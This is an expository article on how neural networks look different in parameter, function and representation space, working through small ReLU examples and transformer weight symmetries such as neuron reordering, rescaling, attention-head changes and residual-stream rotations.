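# Parameter space, function space and representation space in the analysis of neural networks

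## Three descriptions of one network: weights, function and activations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes them in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A researcher can describe the trained network by its weights, by the output it gives for every possible input, or by its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Each description has a corresponding mathematical space: parameter space for the weights, function space for the input-output behaviour, and representation space for the activations. These spaces have different coordinates and distances, and two networks that are the same in one space can differ in another.

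The disagreement matters because research often moves between the spaces. Averaging two models operates on their weights, evaluating a model on a test set measures its function, and searching for concepts inside a language model usually involves its activations. A finding about one space does not necessarily hold in the others. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) opens by stating that parameter space is not function space for neural networks.

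### Layers, ReLU and four small networks

Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, which are also weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each entry. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, defines a network as this alternation of affine maps y ↦ Wy + b with an activation function. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would reduce to a single affine map. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer's output belongs to one neuron, and its value for a given input is that neuron's activation.

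A very small network is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x) = a1·ReLU(w1·x) + a2·ReLU(w2·x)

The network takes one number x as input. Two neurons with input weights w1 and w2 turn x into two activations, and the readout weights a1 and a2 combine these into one output. Leaving out the three biases reduces the number of parameters from seven to four. The test cases, written as (w1, w2, a1, a2), are A = (1, −1, 2, 1), B = (−1, 1, 1, 2), C = (10, −1, 0.2, 1) and D = (1, −1, −1, 1).

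At x = 1, A's neurons have activations 1 and 0, and the output is 2·1 + 1·0 = 2. At x = −1, the activations are 0 and 1, and the output is 1. A's graph is a lopsided V, equal to 2x for x ≥ 0 and −x for x < 0. B has A's two neurons in the opposite order, so it adds the same two terms and computes the same function. C multiplies the first neuron's incoming weight by ten and divides its readout weight by ten. Since ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x), the two changes cancel and C also computes A's function.

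D keeps both of A's neurons and changes only the first readout weight, from 2 to −1. Its output is −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = −x, which is a straight line even though each neuron's activation has a kink at zero. The identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x plays a large part in Ramakrishnan's classification of the weight changes that preserve a function.

In all four networks, multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the outputs at x = 1 and x = −1 determine the output for every x.

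### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, and in many models a second vector encodes the token's position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes these embeddings as the initial state of the residual stream, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer at each token position. Every later component computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Interpretability researchers call these steps reading and writing. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a layer reads by applying a linear projection to the stream and writes by adding the result of another linear projection to it.

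A transformer block has two components of this kind, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. At a given position, a head forms a query vector and takes its inner products with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function exponentiates these products and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors, and another matrix combines the outputs of all the heads. The feed-forward layer, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network of the kind described above that then processes each position separately.

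Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a manageable range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation, usually with a learned rescaling afterwards. For a block in the style of GPT-2, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the order of operations, with h for the residual stream and LN for normalisation:

h′ = h + attention(LN(h)), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

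*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the other common arrangement, in which normalisation follows each addition and rescales the stream each time. This matters for studying the stream, because in the GPT-2 arrangement it is a running sum of everything the components have added. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

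### The three spaces and the maps between them

Parameter space is the set of all weight vectors an architecture can have, and one trained network is one point in it. For the small networks, the space is four-dimensional. For a transformer, each point contains every entry of the embedding, attention, feed-forward, normalisation and unembedding weights.

Function space is the set of input-output maps. Two networks with the same output on every input are the same point, so A, B and C are one point and D is another. Nobody can check every input to a large model, so researchers compare outputs on a fixed, finite set of probe inputs. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) explicitly defines an image classifier's function as its outputs on the training and test images, so a two-class classifier becomes a string of zeros and ones.

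Representation space is the vector space in which one layer's activations lie. A layer with m neurons has an m-dimensional representation space, and the network maps each input to a point in it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023) collects these points in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. A network is a single point in parameter space and in function space, but a set of points in representation space, one for each probe input. In a transformer, the researcher has to choose a token position as well as a layer, because the residual stream has a vector at each position.

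The realisation map sends a weight vector to the function it computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use the standard mathematical word "fibre" for the set of all weight vectors that the map sends to one function, and note that in many architectures a fibre has more than one member. In the small example, there are four weights, but two numbers (the outputs at 1 and at −1) determine the function, so whole families of weight vectors must compute the same function. A, B and C belong to one such family.

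The weights also determine the activations of every layer, because running the network produces them. But the function does not determine the weights, as A and B show. It does not determine the activations either, since at x = 1 the first neuron has activation 1 in A and 10 in C.

Let h(x) be the activations of a layer and g the computation that the following layers perform on them, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). In A, h(x) is the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), and g doubles the first entry and adds the second. D has the same h, but its g subtracts the first entry from the second. A layer's activations therefore determine the function only together with the layers that follow. In a transformer, the split into h and g works for the residual stream between two blocks, taken at all token positions. It fails for the neurons of a single feed-forward layer, because the residual stream bypasses them, and for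 the stream at one position, because later attention heads also use earlier positions.

### Distance and invariance

A distance assigns each pair of objects a non-negative number that is the same in both directions and is zero only when the two objects are identical. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third object is never shorter than going straight. The usual distance between two weight vectors is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A minus B is (2, −2, 1, −1), so the squares sum to 10 and the weight distance is √10 ≈ 3.16.

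A distance is invariant under a transformation if applying the transformation leaves it unchanged. Swapping a network's neurons never affects what it computes, but Euclidean weight distance is invariant only if the same swap is applied to both networks. Swapping the neurons of both A and D leaves their weight distance at 3. Swapping only A's neurons turns A into B, and the distance to D grows to √13 ≈ 3.61.

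Klabunde and colleagues use the more demanding notion of invariance for activations. They call a similarity measure invariant under a group of transformations if its score stays the same even when each network's activations are transformed by a different member of the group. A distance with this property is zero for some pairs that are not identical, so they require zero to mean only "equivalent under the group". The choice of group is a judgement about which differences should count as real. Neuron order is nearly always arbitrary, but output order matters because each output entry of a classifier stands for a fixed class. A measure that ignored output order would score two classifiers as equal even if they put all their probability on different classes.

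### The four networks compared

The table uses x = 1 and x = −1 as probe inputs. The output distance is the largest gap between two networks' outputs on the probes. The activation distance is the Euclidean distance between their activations across both neurons and both probes, using the neuron order that makes it smallest.

| Network | Weights (w1, w2, a1, a2) | Activations at x = 1; x = −1 | Outputs at x = 1; x = −1 | Weight distance from A | Output distance from A | Activation distance from A |
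|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 2, 1) | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 2; 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (neurons swapped) | (−1, 1, 1, 2) | (0, 1); (1, 0) | 2; 1 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| C (one neuron rescaled) | (10, −1, 0.2, 1) | (10, 0); (0, 1) | 2; 1 | 9.18 | 0 | 9 |
| D (different readout) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, 0); (0, 1) | −1; 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

D is the closest to A in weight distance, and C is by far the farthest. D is the only network whose outputs differ from A's. B and D have the same activations as A, while C's are different. If we kept the neurons in their listed order, the activation distance from A to B would be 2 instead of 0, only because the neurons are numbered differently.

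According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two real networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer can account for the whole difference, as it does in D. These mismatches also occur in larger networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) constructs wider ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated activation geometry, and others that compute different functions with highly correlated geometry.

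The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of space. At x = −1, all four networks output 1. Someone who tested only negative inputs would wrongly conclude that D computes A's function and that C has A's activations.

Conversely, a slightly better function can require a large change of weights. Suppose the training target is A's function, the loss is the squared error on the two probes, and training has reached the weights (−1, −1, 0.5, 0.5). Both neurons output 0 for positive x, so the network outputs 0 at x = 1, where the target is 2. At x = −1 it outputs the correct value, 1. No small change of the weights lowers the loss, because both neurons output 0 at x = 1 until one of the incoming weights crosses zero. This is therefore a local minimum of the loss in parameter space, but not in function space, because the architecture can produce a nearby function with a lower loss, such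 as one that outputs 0.01 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. Makridakis makes the general point that local minimisers over the weights need not be local minimisers over the functions.

### Early statements of the distinction

By the early 1990s, mathematicians were asking how far a network's function determines its weights. Zhao and colleagues credit Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with observing that hidden neurons can be swapped without changing the function, and Sussmann (1992) with one of the first proofs that, for a class of tanh networks, simple changes of this kind are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function.

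*On model selection and the disability of neural networks to decompose tasks* (Toussaint, 2002) examines how movement in parameter space relates to movement in function space. It separates the set of functions a network can represent from the parametrisation, the coordinates that the weights impose on that set, and defines two tables of derivatives. The parameter metric has an entry for each pair of weights, and the whole table gives the size of the change in outputs that results from a small change in weights. The functional metric has an entry for each pair of inputs. To compute an entry, one multiplies the derivatives of the two outputs with respect to each weight and sums over the weights. The result shows how far a training step on one input also shifts the output on the other.

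For A at x = 1 the output is a1·w1. Its derivatives are 2 with respect to w1 and 1 with respect to a1, so the entry that pairs this input with itself is 2² + 1² = 5. For C the same calculation gives 0.2² + 10² = 100.04. A gradient step with the same step size and target therefore moves C's output about twenty times as far as A's (to first order), even though the two networks compute the same function before the step. The entry that pairs x = 1 with x = −1 is zero in both networks, because no weight affects the output at both inputs. Toussaint did not find this separation in a standard network with three inputs and four hidden neurons. When trained on two patterns that alternated every hundred steps, the network partly forgot each pattern while learning the other, at about the rate that the functional metric predicted.

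In 2018, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis gave the realisation map one of its current names, the parameter-function map, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They argued that training searches among weights, while generalisation, the quality of a network's outputs on new inputs, depends on the function. They drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, and counted how often each of the 2^128 possible functions came up. Sampling parameter space at random gave a very uneven sample of functions. The frequencies ranged over as many orders of magnitude as the samples could resolve, and the frequent functions were simple.

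Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared weight distance with function distance during the training of an image classifier. A weight change of a given size generally changed the function more early in training than late, so the ratio between the two distances varies even within a single run.

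## Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

Networks A, B and C compute the same function because B is A with its two neurons swapped and C is A with one neuron rescaled. Both changes are parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that never affect the function, and they work the same way in networks of any size. Transformers have several more such symmetries. The orbit of a weight vector is the set of all weight vectors that these symmetries can reach from it, and every member of an orbit computes the same function. Weight vectors in different orbits can also compute the same function, because some networks have redundancies that do not come from any general symmetry.

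### Reordering neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer and an activation function φ that acts on each entry separately:

f(x) = W2 φ(W1x + b1) + b2

Row i of W1 and entry i of b1 belong to neuron i, and column i of W2 carries its activation to the outputs. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries. To reorder the neurons, replace W1 by PW1, b1 by Pb1 and W2 by W2Pᵀ. The output stays the same for the following reasons:

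1. The neurons now receive PW1x + Pb1 = P(W1x + b1), which is the old list of values in a new order.
2. Since φ applies the same scalar function to every entry, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: φ(Pz) = Pφ(z).
3. The new readout gives W2PᵀPφ(W1x + b1). The transpose of a permutation matrix undoes the permutation, so PᵀP is the identity and the original output remains.

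Only the second step depends on the activation function. It would fail if one neuron used ReLU and another used tanh, and it fails for most matrices other than permutations. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees takes the vector (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation takes to (0.71, 0.71).

A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) lists 3,072 neurons for each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, so one such layer has 3,072!, or about 10^9,381, orderings. The model has twelve of these layers, which can be ordered independently, giving about 10^112,576 combinations. Two training runs from different random starting weights will practically never number their neurons in the same way, so methods for comparing weights usually search for a good ordering first.

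### Rescaling neurons

ReLU also satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive number c. Let S be a diagonal matrix with one positive factor per neuron. Replacing W1 by SW1, b1 by Sb1 and W2 by W2S⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because the factors pass through ReLU and cancel against S⁻¹. Applying this change to network A with factors 10 and 1 gives network C.

Unlike reordering, rescaling is continuous. The orbit of A consists of all vectors (c, −d, 2/c, 1/d) with positive c and d, together with their swapped versions (−d, c, 1/d, 2/c). These form two separate surfaces in the four-dimensional parameter space, because the first weight is positive on one and negative on the other, and rescaling cannot change a sign. Each surface is unbounded, since c can be arbitrarily large.

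Any elementwise activation function permits reordering, but rescaling needs one that commutes with multiplication by positive numbers. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, note that Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, has this property, while the sigmoid and tanh do not. Tanh has a different symmetry, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) lets one flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron. This gives a finite number of sign choices, 2ⁿ for n neurons.

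GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With GELU, neither rescaling a neuron's input and output nor flipping their signs leaves the function unchanged. For an input of 1, GELU gives about 0.84. Multiplying the input by ten and dividing the output by ten would change this to almost exactly 1, because GELU(10) is almost exactly 10. Flipping the signs of the input and output would change it to about 0.16.

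Rescaling again leaves the function unchanged in many newer language models, but for another reason. Their feed-forward layers use SwiGLU, in which each neuron's activation is the product of a gate value that has passed through a nonlinear function and an "up" value that has not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the corresponding symmetry, which multiplies a neuron's up weights by a constant, divides its outgoing weights by the same constant, and keeps its gate weights fixed.

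Some normalisation layers remove the need for any compensating change. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides the result by the standard deviation. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor multiplies both that result and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the factor cancels, as Zhao and colleagues show.

### Attention heads

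An attention head applies no activation function to the individual entries of its query, key and value vectors, and this permits far more than reordering. Let h_m and h_n be the normalised residual-stream vectors at positions m and n. Up to a constant factor, the score that decides how much position m attends to position n is

(W_Q h_m)ᵀ(W_K h_n) = h_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_n

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Replacing W_Q by UW_Q and W_K by (Uᵀ)⁻¹W_K, for any invertible matrix U, leaves the scores unchanged because Uᵀ and (Uᵀ)⁻¹ cancel in the product. Similarly, for any invertible matrix V, the value matrix W_V can be replaced by VW_V and the head's output matrix W_O by W_OV⁻¹. The head takes a weighted average of value vectors, so multiplying each vector by V multiplies the average by V, and the V⁻¹ in the new output matrix cancels it. Any query, key and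 value biases must be multiplied by the same matrices as the corresponding weights.

Each head in GPT-2 Small is 64 entries wide, so U and V have 64² = 4,096 free entries each. Across the model's 144 heads, this gives 1,179,648 continuous directions in parameter space that leave the function unchanged, just under 1% of the model's 124.4 million weights. Each layer also sums the outputs of its twelve heads, so they can be arranged in any of 12! = 479,001,600 orders without changing the function.

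Kozyra and Bronstein mention a less obvious freedom in the key bias. Adding a vector t to the key bias adds t to every key, so all of a query's scores shift by the same number, the inner product of t with that query. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights stay the same.

Products of matrices also occur outside attention. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a weight matrix and trains an update BA, where B and A are thin matrices (this A is unrelated to the network A). Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that replacing B with Bg⁻¹ and A with gA gives the same update for every invertible g.

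The way most current language models encode position restricts which query-key changes leave the function unchanged. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. The score between positions m and n becomes h_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K h_n, where the rotation R depends on the distance between them. After a query-key change, R stands between Uᵀ and (Uᵀ)⁻¹, so these cancel only if Uᵀ commutes with R for every distance.

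Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out which matrices U still leave the function unchanged under RoPE. U must act on each plane separately, and within a plane it can only rotate and rescale. This leaves two free numbers per plane, so a head of width 64 has 64 continuous query-key directions instead of 4,096. The value-output changes are unaffected, since RoPE does not act on the values. The older sinusoidal encoding leaves all the invertible changes intact, because it adds a fixed vector to each token before attention.

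Tran and colleagues argue that RoPE's smaller symmetry group makes its class of functions strictly larger, and that this helps explain its popularity. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size, though, RoPE would remove about 580,000 symmetry directions, equal to less than half a per cent of the number of weights. So small a gain in expressiveness seems unlikely to account for much of RoPE's success.

Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Heads in a group must then share the same change. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which searches for equivalent weights that lose less accuracy when stored at low precision, uses one value-output rotation per group. It does not use query-key rotations under RoPE because they have too few free parameters to help much.

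### Rotating the residual stream

Because all the blocks add to one residual stream, a change of coordinates in one block's output has to match the coordinates of everything already in the stream. Deng and colleagues find the same coupling in residual image networks, where channels on the skip connection must keep the same order and scale across all the blocks they pass through.

The changes that are possible for the stream as a whole depend on the normalisation layer. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and leaves out the subtraction of the mean. A rotation or reflection Q preserves the length of a vector, and with it the root mean square, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q·RMSNorm(h). This makes the following change possible:

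1. Multiply every vector or matrix that writes to the stream by Q. These are the embeddings, the attention output matrices, the second feed-forward matrices and the biases that go with them.
2. The stream at every layer is now Qh instead of h, because a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on its input side. The reading matrix W receives Q·RMSNorm(h) and computes WQᵀQ·RMSNorm(h), which is what it computed before.

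RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this multiplication does not commute with a rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fix this by multiplying the gains into the next reading matrix before rotating, which leaves a normalisation without gains.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which does not commute with most rotations. For example, LayerNorm takes the vector (3, 1) to (1, −1) by subtracting the mean, 2, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1. Rotating the result by 90 degrees gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), which LayerNorm takes to (−1, 1). The results differ because subtracting the mean removes the component along the all-ones vector, and a rotation generally changes the direction of that vector. A rotation commutes with LayerNorm only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative.

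One can get around this by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm, a step that Ashkboos and colleagues introduced in *SliceGPT* (2024). Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, multiplication by the matrix M = I − (1/d)·11ᵀ, where d is the width of the stream and 1 is the all-ones vector. After it, the mean is zero, so the standard deviation equals the root mean square. With learned gains α and offsets β, this gives

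LayerNorm(h) = diag(α)·RMSNorm(Mh) + β

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same identity with an extra constant that depends on the definition of RMSNorm. Every matrix that writes to the stream can absorb M, and the matrices that read from it can absorb α and β. GPT-2 always normalises the stream before reading it, so these changes leave the function unchanged. The result is an equivalent RMSNorm network, and any rotation of its stream preserves the function. For GPT-2 Small, whose stream has width 768, the rotations have 768·767/2 = 294,528 continuous directions.

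The rotated weights belong to a slightly different architecture, because running them with LayerNorm would subtract the mean in the wrong direction. *SliceGPT* departs further from the original architecture by choosing a different rotation for each block, which requires an extra matrix on the skip connection to convert between the blocks' coordinate systems.

| Part of the network | Changes that preserve the function | Where they stop working |
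|---|---|---|
| Any elementwise activation function | Reordering neurons | Neurons with different activation functions |
| ReLU, Leaky ReLU | Reordering; positive rescaling | Negative factors |
| Tanh | Reordering; sign flips | All other rescaling |
| GELU | Reordering | Rescaling and sign flips |
| SwiGLU | Reordering; rescaling of the up weights | Rescaling of the gate |
| Query-key product | Any invertible matrix | RoPE leaves only rotation and rescaling within each plane |
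| Value-output product | Any invertible matrix | Heads that share values must share the matrix |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Learned gains, until the next matrix absorbs them |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction | All others, until one rewrites it as RMSNorm |

These rotations have no counterpart for the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer. *GaugeQuant* notes that one can rotate the neurons' activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix, but that the earlier weights cannot fully absorb the initial rotation.

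### Redundancy at particular weights

All the changes so far can be made at almost every setting of the weights. Others are possible only where the weights satisfy a special condition, and the four-weight network has several of these.

If both neurons have incoming weight 1, they are duplicates and the output is (a1 + a2)·ReLU(x), which depends only on the sum of the readout weights. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, −1) both compute 2·ReLU(x), although no swap or rescaling turns one into the other. If the readout weights are 1 and −1, the neurons cancel and the network outputs zero, whatever incoming weight they share.

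Duplicates can also make a network wider without changing its function. Theus and colleagues split one neuron into two using the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z), for α between 0 and 1. GELU neurons cannot be split this way, but attention heads can. A head's output is proportional to its output matrix, so two copies of the head can replace it if their output matrices sum to the original.

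A neuron whose readout weight is zero has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any value. The weights of a dead neuron, one that outputs zero on every relevant input, can also change, but less freely. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5) is dead. Its readout weight can take any value, and its incoming weight and bias can change as long as the neuron still outputs zero on those inputs. These changes can affect the network's output on an input of 6, so this redundancy depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for changes that preserve the outputs on one set of inputs but not necessarily on others.

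Network D, whose two kinks cancel, shows a subtler case. Give the network back its biases, and the position of the kink becomes free:

−ReLU(x + t) + ReLU(−x − t) + t = −x for every t

This follows from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z with z = x + t. In A the kinks of the two neurons do not cancel, so moving them would move the corner of the V. GELU satisfies the same identity, so the bends of two neurons in GPT-2 could in principle cancel too.

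Even if every kink is visible, the function may not show which side of it a neuron is active on. For example:

ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(2 − x) = ReLU(−x − 2) + ReLU(x − 2) + 4

Both sides have corners at −2 and 2, but each incoming weight on the right has the opposite sign to its counterpart on the left. The reversal works because the slopes of the two neurons on the left, 1 and −1, sum to zero. If the slopes had been 1 and −3, reversing both neurons would have left a linear term that the output bias could not absorb.

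### Counting the directions that change the function

The amount of redundancy varies across parameter space, so it helps to measure it locally. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, define the functional dimension at a weight vector as, roughly, the number of independent ways in which an infinitesimal change to the weights can alter the function. This is the rank, or number of linearly independent rows, of a table containing the derivative of each output with respect to each weight, with one row for each pair of an input and an output.

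For A, the derivatives of the output with respect to (w1, w2, a1, a2) are (2, 0, 1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, −1, 0, 1) at x = −1. These two vectors are linearly independent, so the functional dimension is 2. The other two directions in parameter space are the two rescalings.

Weight vectors that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions. At (1, 1, 1, 1), where the neurons are duplicates, the output at x = −1 stays at zero under any small change to the weights, so the functional dimension is 1. The vector (1, −1, 2, 0) also computes 2·ReLU(x), but any change to its last weight changes the output at x = −1, and the functional dimension is 2. A small training step could make the network respond to negative inputs from the second vector, but not from the first.

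Grigsby and colleagues give a larger example, a seven-parameter network with one input, two hidden neurons, all three biases and a further ReLU on the output. In one region of parameter space, the function has two corners, two slopes and a height that can all vary independently, so the functional dimension is 5. In another region, the first hidden neuron affects the final ReLU's input only where that input is negative, so it has no effect on the output. The function is then zero up to a corner and a straight line after it. Two numbers describe this function, so the functional dimension is 2.

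The rank depends on the number of inputs. Grigsby and colleagues call the rank for a finite set of inputs the batch functional dimension. It is at most the number of inputs times the number of outputs. A network with a million weights, one output and a thousand training examples therefore has at most a thousand independent directions that affect its training outputs to first order, and each gradient step on those examples is a combination of these directions.

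For ReLU networks in general, rescaling removes one dimension per hidden neuron, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that nearly all fully connected architectures reach this bound somewhere in parameter space. The reduction is small in wide networks. Deng and colleagues calculate that rescaling removes about one weight in W + 1 from a deep network of constant width W. They also use the reduced number of weights to bound how many functions an architecture can represent when outputs count as distinct only if they differ by more than ε. This bound grows like 1/ε to the power of the reduced number of weights, and is divided by the number of neuron orderings, which is about 3.86 × 10^215 for a single layer of 128 neurons.

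Functional dimension reflects only first-order changes. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, uses a measure that also covers higher orders, called the learning coefficient. Within a small region around a minimum of the loss, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε shrinks, possibly times a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the surrounding weights perform almost as well as the minimum.

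If the loss rises quadratically and independently in each of the d weights, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. With A's function as the target, only two of the four directions raise the loss, so λ is 1 instead of 2. In well-behaved cases like this one, λ is half the functional dimension.

Functional dimension and the learning coefficient can give different results at special points. For example, a single neuron a·ReLU(wx) with a target of zero and squared error on x = 1 and x = −1 has the loss a²w². At a = w = 0, both first derivatives of the output are zero, so the functional dimension is 0, even though increasing both weights together changes the function. The area where a²w² is below ε shrinks like √ε·log(1/ε), so the learning coefficient is 1/2.

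### When the known symmetries are all there are

In the early 1990s, proofs by Sussmann and by Fefferman and Markel (1993) settled how far a tanh network's function determines its weights. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, the function determines both the architecture and the weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. In Sussmann's case of one hidden layer, the conditions exclude neurons with a zero readout weight, neurons with constant output, and pairs of neurons that are identical up to sign. A small random change to the weights removes all three, so the exceptions have zero volume in parameter space. The function of nearly every tanh network therefore determines its weights up to a finite number of alternatives.

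The result is less simple for ReLU networks because it depends on the number of layers. With one hidden layer, the function determines most weight vectors up to reordering and rescaling, a result that Grigsby and colleagues credit to Rolnick and Kording. The exceptions, such as D with its movable kink, again require exact coincidences among the weights. With more layers, the exceptions can fill whole regions of parameter space, as in the seven-parameter network with a second ReLU on its output. This happens because a later ReLU can hide an earlier neuron's contribution, which then stays hidden when the weights change slightly.

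*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* shows that if the input and all hidden layers of a deep network have a width of at least two, there is an open region of parameter space (one that contains all sufficiently small changes to its members) in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. The paper also constructs an open region where continuous changes other than rescaling preserve the function, even though removing any neuron would alter it. Pruning useless neurons therefore does not guarantee that the remaining weights are unique. According to Zhao and colleagues, 2023 experiments by Grigsby and others found that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetries rises with width and falls with depth.

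Deng and colleagues nevertheless prove that reordering and positive rescaling are complete for ReLU networks in a different sense. They consider rules that assign a new weight vector to every weight vector in the space without changing the function, and that are smooth enough for their behaviour near one point to determine them everywhere. Every such rule is a fixed reordering combined with positive rescalings. The exceptions are compatible with this result because a redundancy like D's cannot extend to such a rule for the whole space. The theorem therefore rules out further universal symmetries, but a particular trained network may still have extra freedom of its own.

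A result similar to the one for tanh holds for attention. Tran and colleagues restate a 2025 theorem about a single attention layer without position encoding. Suppose all the query, key, value and output matrices have full rank, and no two heads have the same query-key product. Then any other layer that meets these conditions and computes the same function has the same number of heads, and differs only by a reordering of the heads and the invertible changes inside them. Random weights satisfy these conditions with probability one. Tran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for RoPE, with the smaller set of query-key changes. Both theorems assume that the whole output of one attention layer is fixed, whereas the function of a complete transformer fixes only the final output.

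## What distances, norms and curvature computed from weights can show

Networks A and C compute the same function but lie 9.18 apart in parameter space, while A and D lie only 3 apart and compute different functions. The usual argument against comparing raw weights extends this observation to networks from separate training runs:

1. Weight vectors that a parameter symmetry relates compute the same function.
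2. Independent training runs settle on arbitrary members of an orbit.
3. The Euclidean distance changes when a symmetry acts on only one of the two networks.
4. A large distance between two independently trained networks therefore does not show that their functions differ.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds exactly in algebra but only almost exactly on a computer, where rescaled weights may round differently. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this rounding error by rescaling ReLU neurons by powers of two, which binary arithmetic handles without rounding.

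The second premise holds for reordering but not for every symmetry. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) derive the premise for reordering from two conditions. The random starting weights must be equally likely in any neuron order, and reordering the neurons before training must give the same result as reordering them afterwards. Standard initialisation meets the first condition. Gradient descent and Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, meet the second because they update every neuron by the same rule. A method that set each neuron's learning rate by its position in the order would fail the second condition.

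Rescaling meets neither condition. Initial weights have a typical size, so a network is unlikely to start with a weight of 10 next to one of 0.2. Gradient steps also do not commute with rescaling. For C to remain a copy of A with one neuron scaled by ten, each step would have to move C's first incoming weight ten times as far as A's. But the derivative of f(1) with respect to that weight is a1, which is 2 in A and 0.2 in C, so a gradient step towards the same target moves C's weight a tenth as far. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled classifiers and continued training, the flatness of the loss quickly returned to a more typical value. Independent runs therefore end with neurons in an arbitrary order but with fairly predictable scales.

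Rescaling is a bigger problem than the third premise suggests, because it can change the distance between two networks even when both are rescaled in the same way. A and D differ only in their first readout weight, which is 2 in A and −1 in D, so the distance between them is 3. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its readout weight by ten in both networks changes the readout weights to 0.2 and −0.1. This reduces the distance to 0.3, but each network still computes the same function as before.

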